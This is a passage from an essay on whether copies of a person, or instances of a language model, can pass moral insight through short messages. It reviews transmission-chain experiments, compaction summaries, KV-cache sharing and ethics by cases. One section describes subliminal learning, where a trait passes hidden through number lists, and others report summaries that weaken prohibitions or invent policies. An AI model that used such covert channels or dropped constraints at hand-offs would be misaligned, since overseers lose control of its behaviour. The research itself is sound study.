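The tree can also keep the original messages. If the fifth reader follows a pointer to the first writer's message and skips the versions in between, only one hand-off separates them, and the chance rises from 0.23 to 0.63. This takes reading time, and the reader has to know which original is worth opening.

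What the reader sees first may also matter. Bartlett repeatedly showed people a painting of a man and a boy for a fraction of a second. One person took the man for a seated woman in a white apron. On the second showing they decided she was standing, but their account changed little over the next 36 showings. A copy that has already accepted a summary might likewise stick to that interpretation when it reads the original, so it would probably do better to read the original first.

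Checking also helps by making each message more accurate. Suppose the sender rereads each message and catches half of the wrong ones, so that 95% match the sender's view, and readers know this. The chance for sampling readers then rises to 0.79 after one hand-off and 0.37 after five. With 99% accuracy, it is still 0.79 after five. The chance would still fall to 0.2 eventually, but few trees would be deep enough for that to matter.

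It might be even better for the reader to tell the writer what it concluded. Most losses come from readers who got the right message, so proofreading the message may miss the problem. If a reader replied, "So we should choose a home with better nursing," the writer could catch the misunderstanding. This check requires the dialogue that strong HCH allows.

Finally, a node may be able to look at the case itself. In the basic model, a reader learns only from the previous one. If each reader who would otherwise hold the old view also has a 30% chance of noticing the problem unaided, the chance that a reader holds the new view settles at about 0.58 rather than 0.2. Theory and experiments on language learning similarly suggest that both the learners' biases and the structure of the world can affect where a chain ends. A tree would benefit from this if it gave every node the full description of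 the care-home case, but not if it split the case into small pieces. The improvement would come from copies rediscovering the insight, so it would be a poor measure of how well messages convey it.

### A wheel that improved without anyone understanding it

A chain can sometimes improve what it passes on even if nobody understands it, although the drift so far has looked like a reason to pass on more understanding. In a 2019 experiment in Lille, 140 students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where they put the wheel's centre of mass.

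The students worked in 28 chains of five and had five attempts each. In half of the chains, each student saw the previous student's last two wheel designs and their speeds. From the first student to the last, the average final speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres per hour, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The researchers also showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of ten for the first students and 4.5 for the last.

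In the other 14 chains, students could also send a theory of up to 340 characters, about half the message limit in Ought's experiments. The wheels improved at much the same rate, and understanding barely changed, although the last students did slightly better if they had inherited a theory. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about keeping the weights near the axle, 17 received one about the centre of mass, only 6 received a complete theory covering both, and 18 received something irrelevant.

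A theory about one of the two factors improved students' understanding of that factor but worsened their understanding of the other. Students who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced wheel could do. Students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap. This suggests that the theories did harm mainly by narrowing what people tried. With only two factors, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Most moral problems have many factors, so learning more about one might not make up for overlooking the rest.

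### What would a faster wheel be in ethics?

The moral equivalent of a wheel design might be a case with a verdict, and that of a theory might be a principle such as "always ask the parent first". A copy that inherits this principle would look for people nobody has consulted. If a daughter does all the nursing and her family takes her for granted, the copy might overlook her because everyone did ask her and she said she was fine.

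It is hard to find an equivalent of speed for moral insights. The students could keep a good design without understanding it because they could time it. Customs can improve in a similar way outside a tree of copies. A hospital might start asking patients before it moves them because complaints fall when it does, even if nobody there has a theory of consent. Copies thinking about the care home get no complaints from the parent, so they can't use complaints to tell whether their ideas are improving.

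If they kept only the verdicts that most fresh copies approve of, they would select for the views that the person began with and remove the surprising ones, because fresh copies judge by the prior. Consistency between verdicts is easier to check without favouring the prior, but the verdicts can be consistent even if all of them leave out the parent.

The best substitute is probably the answer key suggested earlier, the person's own verdicts after long reflection. It is too slow to use at every hand-off, but a tester could use it to compare two sets of chains. In one set, each copy would pass on two cases with verdicts, and in the other it would also pass on a principle of up to 340 characters. This comparison is practical with language models because researchers can copy them exactly. If the wheel results apply here, the copies with a principle will do better on the case of the contract signed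 in the morning and worse on the case of the daughter.

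## Do language models pass on moral understanding to their own copies?

Unlike a person, a language model can be copied, and a company can run millions of copies, or instances, of the same model. Each instance starts without knowing what the others have done, and instances usually communicate by text, which makes them the nearest existing thing to the nodes of a deliberation tree. No published study seems to test whether one instance can pass moral understanding to another, but researchers have measured what happens to tone, disagreement, prohibitions and newly learned rules when one instance writes for the next. They have also tried to rebuild people's judgements from a few written principles.

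### Weights, context and summaries

A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and they hold everything the model knows before a conversation starts. Its context is the text it has been given and what it has written so far. Instances of one model have the same weights and differ only in their contexts. If one instance thinks about the care home for a hundred pages, its whole increment comes from those pages. A person's increment could also include unwritten changes in what they notice.

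A model can read only a limited amount at once, so on long tasks it has to shorten its context and continue from the shorter version, a process developers call compaction. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), the coding tools Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) do this by default by having the model write a summary. Instances therefore routinely write summaries for their successors, though mostly about software.

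*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints OpenAI's instructions for these summaries in Codex. The model has to write for another model that will resume the task, and include progress, key decisions, constraints, the user's preferences, the next steps and any essential data. This list has no obvious place for a doubt that the model can't yet explain.

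*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out a more basic difficulty. The writer has to finish the summary before it knows what the next question will be. This matters a great deal for moral understanding, which shows in judgements about new cases. A node that expects a question about moving the parent may leave out what its reader would need to judge the case of the live-in nurse.

### Texts that settle towards the middle

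Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, adapted Bartlett's method to six language models. One instance produced a new text from a human-written one, a fresh instance did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. Depending on the chain, the instances had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers measured each version's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

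They then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value on each measure from its initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, running chain after chain brings the value closer and closer to I / (1 − s), which is called an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I were 0.4 and s were 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, the attractor would be 0.5. After one chain, a gloomy text that started at −0.5 would end at 0.3 and a cheerful one that started at 0.9 would end at 0.58, so the gap between them would shrink from 1.4 to 0.28.

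Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and measure. The pull was strongest when the models had to continue a text and weakest when they had to rephrase one. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing. This is similar to the drift towards the prior in chains of human learners, although the researchers chose not to assume that models have priors. A tree might therefore keep an insight longer if its nodes only restated what they read, but then they would do no thinking of their own.

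The models in that experiment are now old, and none of the four measures concerns morality. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) came closer to moral content and used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each instance had to share the important parts of a text with the next, in chains of 100 steps. The researchers ran 100 chains for each text.

One text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data and explained that every approach involves a trade-off. By the end of the chains, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned a trade-off. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Later versions tended to offer a framework for thinking about the issue instead of describing people who disagreed.

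Another text gave four arguments about whether to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses. Two were obvious arguments, about housing costs and neighbourhood character. The other two, about emissions and residents having a say in the decision, were valid but less obvious. In this text and a similar one about a campus speaker, the final versions kept 25% of the content of the obvious arguments and 14% of the content of the others. When each argument was passed on alone, the obvious ones had little or no advantage.

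The point about the parent is much like the one about residents having a say. It concerns how the family decides, and any report also has to cover the parent's need for nursing, which could displace it. If the housing result applies here, the point might be passed on well in a message of its own but badly in one that also covers fees and medical care.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed on posts about leaving a job, each expressing a different emotion, and a language model classified the results. Posts that expressed anger or anxiety nearly always kept that emotion. But of the posts that expressed disgust, in the sense of moral condemnation, only 16% still did so after ten steps and 4% after 100. Most of them came to express hope. In the human retelling experiment by Breithaupt and colleagues, however, stories stayed about as positive or negative as they began.

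The messages lost more at the last step, when the researchers told an instance to write the final message for a human reader. The share of anxious posts that still sounded anxious fell from 96% to 27%. A node at the top of a tree could distort a faithful report in the same way, by making it reassuring for the person who asked.

These chains are much longer than a tree would need, and the instruction to share only the important parts encouraged cuts. The results also overstate the harm in one respect, because none of the texts contained an increment. A fresh instance could probably produce the lost arguments about privacy when asked.

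*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) gives a slight reason to prefer copies. In its translation chains, distortion often grew when the researchers mixed models or languages.

### A prohibition becomes a caveat

An agent is a model that acts on a computer, for example by editing files. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) argues that an agent whose context has been shortened may still understand its objective but lose track of what it may not do. The insight about the care home is a limit on what may be done, and a summary could easily keep the objective of good nursing but drop the condition that nobody should decide without the parent.

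*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how such a restriction weakens. When the next instance received a fixed restriction directly, the restriction survived in all 120 trials. It survived less reliably when the researchers had the hand-off summarised or surrounded the restriction with expressions of agreement. A summary can turn an order to stop into a caveat, and repeated agreement can make an objection look like part of a consensus. Both happen, for example, when a copy writes "some concern about consultation" in a report full of good news about the nursing.

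*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) is about the opposite mistake, in which an agent's summary for its successor contains a policy that nothing in the earlier work supports. For example, a node that once wondered whether the child should ask the parent could leave behind the rule "always ask the parent first", and its reader couldn't tell that nobody had thought the rule through.

Sometimes the writer doesn't mention what it knows. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), one agent had to build software with the help of sub-agents, which saw only what it wrote to them. In 29 of 292 builds, or about 10%, the main agent had information that the work needed but never passed it on. Most of these builds were for compliance review, where they scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Omissions may have been more likely on harder tasks, so they may not explain the whole difference. Collins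 would call this knowledge relational, and the main agent would have shared it if a sub-agent had asked.

### Learning that a note cannot carry yet

The omissions in these studies concern facts and orders that someone gave the agent, whereas a moral insight is something the node works out for itself. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this kind of knowledge using 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover.

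In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. The first button starts a timed operation, and the second completes it only if the dials are right and the player has made one further move. The screen doesn't explain any of these rules. Each round, which Liu calls a life, has a different layout, so a player can't repeat the moves that worked before. The score runs from 0 to 5.

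Liu compared one instance that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight instances that played one life each. Each player in the chain read a note of up to 300 characters, played, and wrote a note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. For most of them, the eighth player did about as well as the single instance did after four lives.

These scores come close to supplying a retained share. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two strongest models, an instance without any information scored 1.96, the later players in the chain scored 3.77, and the instance that remembered everything scored 4.41 in the same lives. That gives

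(3.77 − 1.96) / (4.41 − 1.96) ≈ 74%

The figure ranges from 52% to 81% across the six models. It measures more than the messages, because each player in the chain saw only one life and a note, and so never had the single instance's experience to pass on.

To find out where the rest went, Liu changed one thing at a time. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores on the ten games where its chain lost the most:

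| Arrangement | Score in lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Each player reads a note based on the last note and one life | 1.65 |
| Each player reads a note based on the full record of earlier lives | 3.47 |
| Each player reads the full record itself | 4.29 |
| One instance plays all eight lives | 4.24 |

A fresh instance given the full record did as well as the original player, so replacing the player caused no loss. Compressing the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82 points, about 70% of the total loss.

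Liu's explanation is that notes carry conclusions. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but the next writer added a missing rule only 14% of the time. Some rules take several lives to work out, and until then players have only odd observations that none of them can interpret alone. Writers leave these observations out because their importance isn't yet clear, so the next player can't compare them with its own.

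A felt tension is an observation of this kind. One copy might notice the packed suitcase and another that the plan never names the parent, and neither might think its observation worth a sentence in its message. A copy that read both sets of notes in full could see the connection. In the games, telling the writer to record evidence or unexplained observations hardly helped, but access to the full record did. A tree can give its nodes this access through pointers to the full record, if they have time to read it.

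GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing on games that it could solve within two lives. Messages may work similarly well for moral insights that one node can reach and state, but the chain will probably lose insights that build up over many nodes' work.

The experiment reveals little about understanding that is hard to put into words, because Liu built every game so that its rules fit into 300 characters. One hint is that several notes by the games' designers stated every rule, yet a model that read them failed until the designers reworded them. Much like the student in Polanyi's example of the cross-sections, the model had a complete description but could not act on it. Liu's code is not public, so others can't yet rerun the games.

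Comparing a summary with the full record can also understate what the summary loses, because models often perform worse when given a very long text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes a correction. It measures failure as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, and adds the failure caused by the record's length to the measured gap between summary and record. Suppose an instance succeeds 75% of the time with the summary and 90% with the record, but would succeed 95% of the time with the record if length did no harm. The summary's loss is then ln(0.95 / 0.75), or about 0.24, rather than ln(0.90 / 0.75), or about 0.18.

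### Rebuilding judgements from a few principles

A more direct way to test moral messages would be to have one instance condense many of a person's verdicts into a few sentences, then see whether another instance can recover the verdicts from those sentences. Findeis and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do something close to this with preferences between pairs of texts. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles, while the inverse method tries to infer such a list from the preferences.

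The task is to find a list of at most n principles such that a model judging the same pairs by that list agrees with the original preferences on as many pairs as possible. A language model first proposes principles that might explain individual choices. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the choices, and discards those that predict poorly.

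In the experiment by Cushman and colleagues, many people could not state the principle behind their judgements, but the researchers could infer it by comparing their verdicts. Similarly, the uneasy node in a tree could judge 30 variants of the care-home case, and another instance could look for the pattern in its verdicts. The node's own account of its unease might then matter less.

High agreement doesn't prove that the principles helped the reader. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, found that models have a good deal of moral judgement before anyone trains them to be helpful assistants, and that researchers can bring it out without human labels. A reader would therefore get many verdicts right without the list. As with the retained share, a fair test subtracts those verdicts, then compares what the list adds with what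 the original examples would add.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a language model reads examples of how someone rated things and writes a short description of the person's values. The study compares how well different descriptions predict that person's ratings. The model's descriptions kept at least 70% of the useful information in the examples and were more informative than demographic facts such as age.

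This is probably the most encouraging figure for short messages about values. However, it compares the profile only with the examples, so anything about the person that the examples don't show doesn't count as a loss. The profile also describes a stranger, whereas a message in HCH has to convey a small change in someone the reader already knows. A sentence such as "values family and independence" may predict a stranger's ratings fairly well but still be useless to a copy of that person.

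The right principle may not be enough for the reader either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models endorsed abstract principles but did not follow them when judging concrete cases. A reader could accept "don't decide without the parent" and still approve of the contract signed in the morning.

### What can a model put into words?

Whether an instance could write down a moral insight depends on how much of its own processing it can report. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), using a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures how changes in a model's internal activity affect the words the model goes on to produce, averaged over many contexts. In *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, Bownds (2026) says the lens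 identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such internal states the J-space. They argue that the model can report these states and use them in deliberate reasoning, but that most of its processing is automatic and inaccessible to it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between planning a shopping trip and keeping one's balance. The idea comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss how far the comparison with that theory holds. A written message depends only on whether the model can report the state, not on whether it is conscious of it.

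The instance has a fair chance of writing down its unease about the care home if that unease forms in the J-space. If it forms elsewhere, the instance's verdicts may change without the instance being able to explain why. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that researchers can read broad moral concerns from the activity of a model's middle layers, but the model itself may not be able to report them. Similarly, the experimenters in the nonsense-syllable study knew which syllables preceded a shock, while the subjects did not.

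*Self-Interpretability* (2025) directly tested models' reports about their own choices, though the choices had no moral content. The models chose on behalf of characters, for example between two breakfast cereals for Jean Valjean. The researchers worked out from the choices how much weight each feature carried, then asked the models to state the weights. For GPT-4o, the correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.46. After training on similar reports, it was 0.71, so the reports accounted for about half of the variation in the weights, up from about a fifth.

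Models can describe part of what drives their choices and can learn to do it better. But these models were given a list of features to assign weights to, while the node has to discover that the missing conversation is a feature. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design and puts the choices and the reports in separate contexts, so that a model can't infer its weights by rereading its answers. A node usually has its verdicts in view when it explains them, so it might just be inventing a rule that fits.

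### Passing the state instead of the text

Language models can also share data other than text. As a model reads, each layer of its network computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every word or part of a word. The model stores these in a KV cache and uses them in later steps instead of reading the text again. A second instance that receives this cache can continue as if it had read the text itself.

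Sharing caches works best between copies of the same model. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies can use one another's caches directly, while different models generally need some form of translation. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how to join the sender's cache to the receiver's instructions and renumber the positions so the two form one sequence.

*KVMARK* (2026) cites consistent improvements over text in mathematics, common-sense questions and programming. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports early experiments in which the sender and receiver had different contexts. Passing a compressed cache raised the share of exactly correct answers by 23% and a looser measure of overlap with the correct answer by 7.5%, and it was 8.5 times faster than text. According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*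 (2026), the multi-agent systems in use still communicate only in natural language.

The weights and the text together determine the cache, so a copy that read everything the sender had read and written would compute much the same cache. The gain from sharing the cache instead of a short message therefore comes mainly from what the message left out, rather than from something words can't express. Systems in which a model reasons in numbers without writing words are an exception, because no transcript of that reasoning exists.

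This also makes language models better suited than people to strong HCH. Ought could not store a worker's state of mind and question it later, but anyone who keeps an instance's full transcript can question that instance later as often as they like.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used 73 pairs of sentences that end in "is morally", such as one about stealing medicine for a dying child. In each of 14 models, the researchers found components whose output changed the model's moral answer when copied from one sentence of a pair to the other. Copying this internal state changes a verdict, but there is no sign yet that it also transfers the ability to judge other cases. The researchers also ask whether these components respond to moral content or only to certain cue words.

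### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass between models through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers, and the student sometimes came to favour cats.

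Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect traits to pass from a teacher model to a student when both start from the same weights. Training adjusts the student's weights to imitate the teacher's output, and under suitable conditions any such adjustment moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher. In their experiments, traits did not pass between models with independent starting weights.

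Later papers disagree about how robust the effect is and what it needs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect disappears unless researchers use a common shortcut, training a small add-on to the network rather than all its weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) maintains that shared starting weights are necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that neither the shortcut nor shared starting weights are necessary, at least in models that have not yet been trained as assistants. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which compares 30 traits, notes that the effect seems brittle.

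Subliminal learning shows that a text, even a list of numbers, can carry information about its writer that no reader would notice. We should not expect the same of messages in a tree, because the student model changed through training, while a node only reads the messages in its context and its weights stay the same. The signal also does not lie in what the text means, since shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys it. Moral understanding has to survive paraphrase, because each node puts what it has grasped into its own words.

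### Agreement that no message produced

Suppose one instance of a model decides that the care-home plan is wrong and writes to another instance, which agrees. The message may have conveyed the first instance's moral understanding, or any instance of that model may have judged the plan wrong without the message. Because the instances share weights, this second explanation is much more likely than it would be with two people.

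*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how similar the errors of small models are when they estimate unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. If n answers have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1. By the same formula, thirty answers from thirty different models would be worth about 1.7, which is not much better.

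*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found a similar problem in the card game Hanabi, where instances had to work out what a teammate knew. All three observers were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. This was mostly because some teammates were hard for any observer to read, and mixing models didn't fix this. Choosing a better model may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer as each other.

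The researchers could recognise shared errors because these tasks have correct answers. On a moral question, thirty instances that approve of the care-home plan would look like thirty considered opinions. An experiment on messages therefore needs to compare copies that have read a message with a copy that has read nothing, as the retained share does.

With language models, such an experiment would be cheap, and fresh instances could judge each case several times to average out random variation. The main obstacle might be gaining any new understanding to send. Extra thinking improves a model's answers in mathematics, where anyone can check the result, but if an hour of thought about the care home doesn't change the model's verdicts on the new cases, even a perfect message would add nothing.

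## What kind of short message carries the most?

A node with 650 characters for its insight about the care home could send a bare verdict, such as "Do not arrange the move yet." It could also state a principle, describe two cases that differ in one respect, or tell a story. If it can't yet explain its unease, it could ask the reader to imagine a scene, or report what still bothers it and what might settle the matter. Every form relies on something the reader already has.

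| Form | What the reader must already have | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Trust in the writer | The reader can't apply it to a new case |
| Principle | Enough moral practice to know when it applies | The reader follows it to the letter |
| Two cases that differ in one feature | Reactions to both cases, and an eye for the difference | The reader picks out the wrong difference |
| Story | Experience that makes the events matter | The reader draws another moral from it |
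| Instructions for imagining a scene | Time, and memories like the writer's | The reader imagines it and feels nothing, or feels only what the writer suggested |
| Report of an unresolved tension | Time to continue the work | The reader dismisses it as undecided |

Nobody seems to have compared all six on a moral question. But philosophers and lawyers have long argued about rules and cases, and psychologists have measured what people learn from descriptions, demonstrations and comparisons.

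### Principles for people who know the practice

Polanyi called rules like "always ask the parent first" maxims. In a passage quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), he wrote that a maxim can't replace practical knowledge of an art, and can guide the art only if people can integrate the maxim into that knowledge. His examples included golf and poetry. "Let the club do the work" may help a golfer, but not someone who has never held a club.

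In *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, Tsoukas (2002) explains the point with Polanyi's example of a map. A traveller has to work out where they are on the map, find the route, and recognise the landmarks. No map, however detailed, can do this for them. Someone who reads "ask people before you decide for them" likewise has to judge what counts as a decision, and whether a remark over dinner counts as asking.

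A fresh copy can do most of this because it has the person's whole moral practice. A maxim that would be useless to a stranger may therefore work between copies. The exception is whatever the node has only just learned to notice. If the node took three hours to see that the parent was missing from the plan, a fresh copy that believes in asking may look at the same plan and not realise that nobody has asked the parent.

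Tsoukas denies that anyone can convert tacit knowledge into explicit statements, but he thinks talking can draw people's attention to features of their own practice they had overlooked. This suggests writing principles about where to look as well as what to do, such as "Check whether the person the plan is about appears in it as anything but someone to move." If the plan is to move a parent with advanced dementia, a copy can't obey "always ask the parent first", but it can still make this check and find that the parent appears only as someone to move. It then has to work out what to do about it, which takes longer than obeying a rule.

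### Carrying judgement through cases

*Tradition and Practical Knowledge* quotes Polanyi, who also thought that examples of its practice are the only way to pass on an art that people can't define. Casuists and judges have used written examples this way for centuries.

Casuistry is moral reasoning from case to case. A casuist starts with a paradigm, a case whose verdict nobody doubts, and gradually changes the circumstances to see how far the verdict holds. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s both had worked on an American national commission on research with human subjects, Jonsen as a member and Toulmin as a consultant. The members came from different religious and philosophical backgrounds. They mostly agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable, but gave different principles for their judgments. Jonsen and Toulmin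 concluded that the members were more certain about the cases than about the principles.

If the same is true within one person, a node's verdicts on cases may be more reliable than its explanation of them, so it might do better to send a few of the verdicts.

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of using clever distinctions to excuse almost anything. Casuistry works only as well as people agree on the paradigms and on which of them a new case resembles. Copies agree on the paradigms from the start, but they can still disagree about resemblance. One copy may think that arranging the care home is like taking a frightened child to hospital, where nobody waits for the child's permission, while another may think it is like giving away the dog. Much of the node's insight could be the move from the first comparison to the second, which fits in a very short message such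 as "treat this like the dog, not like the hospital".

Courts follow earlier decisions, so judges also have to decide which resemblances matter. In 1932 the House of Lords heard the case of a woman who said she had fallen ill after finding the remains of a snail in her ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, but the judges held that the manufacturer still owed her a duty of care. Three years later, the Privy Council applied the decision to an Australian who had caught a skin disease from chemicals left in woollen underwear. The judges didn't need a rule about underwear to see that the snail was irrelevant and that the customer's inability to discover the danger mattered. They knew this partly from the earlier judges' written reasons and partly from their own training.

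Grant Lamond argued in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005) that later courts must treat an earlier decision as correct on its facts, but that it doesn't bind them to a rule. They may find a better reason for the decision, or point to a fact that makes the new case different. This would be useful in a deliberation tree, because people often misreport what their judgements depend on. Suppose a node wrongly believes that its unease is about the promise. If it sends only a principle about promises, the reader can't recover the insight, but if it also describes the case and gives its verdict, the reader can look for a better reason.

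### One case may not be enough

People can read a helpful case and not use it. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. Without help, about 10% of people think of aiming several weak rays from different directions. About 30% thought of it after reading a story about a general who divides his army and sends it towards a fortress along several roads. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about 75% found the solution.

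A node's reader has the equivalent of this hint at first, because it knows the message is about the care home, but it has no hint when another question arrives. A copy that understood "This is like the dog" may not think of the dog when someone asks about a couple who accept a job abroad before telling their teenage child.

Comparing two cases seems to help people apply what they learn from them. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation strategies to novices through written cases. Those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately, and the more support people had in making the comparison, the more often they used the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) found that business students were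 nearly three times as likely to use a strategy if they had drawn an analogy between two cases. The same researchers found in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* that, for people who negotiated in teams, analysing the cases separately was no better than having no training.

These pairs shared a strategy but differed on the surface, as the dog and the care home do. The results suggest that the node should prompt its reader to compare the two ("What did my parents do about the dog that we are now doing?") instead of just mentioning the dog.

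The study by Cushman and colleagues is the closest evidence on pairs of cases that differ in only one feature and have opposite verdicts. People often judged two such stories differently without being able to give an adequate reason. A reader can thus learn the right verdicts from a contrasting pair without knowing what separates the cases, so it would be sensible for a writer who can name the difference to do so.

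### When telling beats showing

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, tested whether people can pass on in words what they learned from examples. They recruited 224 people online and paired each teacher with a student. The teacher clicked through 50 pictures of imaginary creatures to find out which belonged to a species. Membership depended on a rule the teacher hadn't been told, such as having purple petals or thorns. The teacher then explained the species to the student in a chatroom, and both sorted 50 new creatures.

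Students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, and the conversations took 57 seconds less on average than the teachers had spent on the examples. Some of that time difference may exist only because teachers had to click on every picture. The accuracy gap alone doesn't give the retained share, which also depends on how well students would have done without a message. If teachers had scored 85% and uninformed students 60%, the retained share would be (79.7 − 60) / (85 − 60), or about 79%.

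Students also inherited their teachers' mistakes. Their answers differed from their own teacher's on 11.1 of the 50 creatures, and from those of other teachers of the same species on 13.5. The worst failures came from odd descriptions. One teacher compared bugs without wings to a worm with a straightened body and never used the word "wings".

Most teachers made general statements about the species, such as "they have saber teeth", rather than describing individual creatures. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) examined when this works better than a demonstration. Learners played a simple game in which they collected objects. Each object won or lost a point depending on its colour, its shape and whether it was solid or hollow. The teacher could see the values, and after each of ten rounds either sent the learner a message or played the round while the learner watched. At the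 end, the learners had to give the value of each of the eight possible objects.

In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, learners who received messages did better than those who watched demonstrations, especially when the rule was complicated. Those who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colours or shapes. Their messages were much less useful, because they had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative". Demonstrations worked as well as before, because the teacher collected the valuable objects and the learner, who could see the colours, looked for what they had in common. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had already found that demonstration is less affected than explanation when teacher and learner perceive different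 things.

An uneasy node can be in the same position as the teachers who couldn't see the colours. It knows that this plan is wrong and that another would be fine, but not which feature makes the difference. It should then send several cases with its verdicts so the reader can look for the pattern. If it later works out which feature matters, it should say so directly.

These findings plausibly carry over to one part of the moral task, because a moral increment often consists in learning that a certain feature matters, which the reader then uses to sort new cases. But the creatures and shapes had a handful of visible features, whereas the node's reader may not think of "who took part in the decision" as a feature at all. The rule that thorns make something a member of a species also had no reason behind it to understand, so a student who memorised it had learned everything there was to learn.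 A copy may sort cases about parents correctly and still not grasp why being left out matters. The negotiation studies come closer, because people had to see the point of a strategy to use it in a new situation. But a better deal shows that a negotiation strategy worked, and the copies have no comparable evidence to go by.

### What a paraphrase leaves out

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks some moral content is lost in paraphrase. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990) she discusses a scene from Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl* in which Adam Verver comes to accept that his married daughter must live apart from him. He pictures her as a creature floating and shining in a warm summer sea. A summary might be that he recognises her as a grown woman with a life of her own. Nussbaum argues that this summary omits part of what he achieves, because he could have recognised the same facts with resentment.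 The way he pictures her is part of what is good about his response.

If she is right, a node that turns its insight into a principle has already changed the insight. In the care-home case, two copies could both believe that the parent should have a say, but one might see the parent as an obstacle to the plan and the other as someone about to lose their kitchen, neighbours and habits. They would ask the parent the same question in very different ways, and the parent would notice.

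Short messages may still work. James's image fits into 650 characters, and a node can copy it word for word. The problem arises when the next node rewords it, so a tree meant to preserve such content should have its nodes quote these passages unchanged. The image also depends on the hundreds of pages around it, which give a reader a sense of what the daughter means to her father, but a copy needs no such pages about the parent because it already remembers the parent.

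Nussbaum wanted to keep general rules. She describes good judgement as a kind of conversation between rules and the perception of particulars. Images need rules as a check, because a beautiful picture of the wrong thing can move people.

### Four messages about the care home

Suppose the node considers four messages. All of them fit within the limit of 650 characters. The shortest, with 258, states a principle:

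> Do not arrange the move yet. The plan breaks the promise, but the main wrong is that we are deciding without the parent. Before any decision that will change how someone lives, ask them while their answer can still change what happens.

Another describes a pair of cases:

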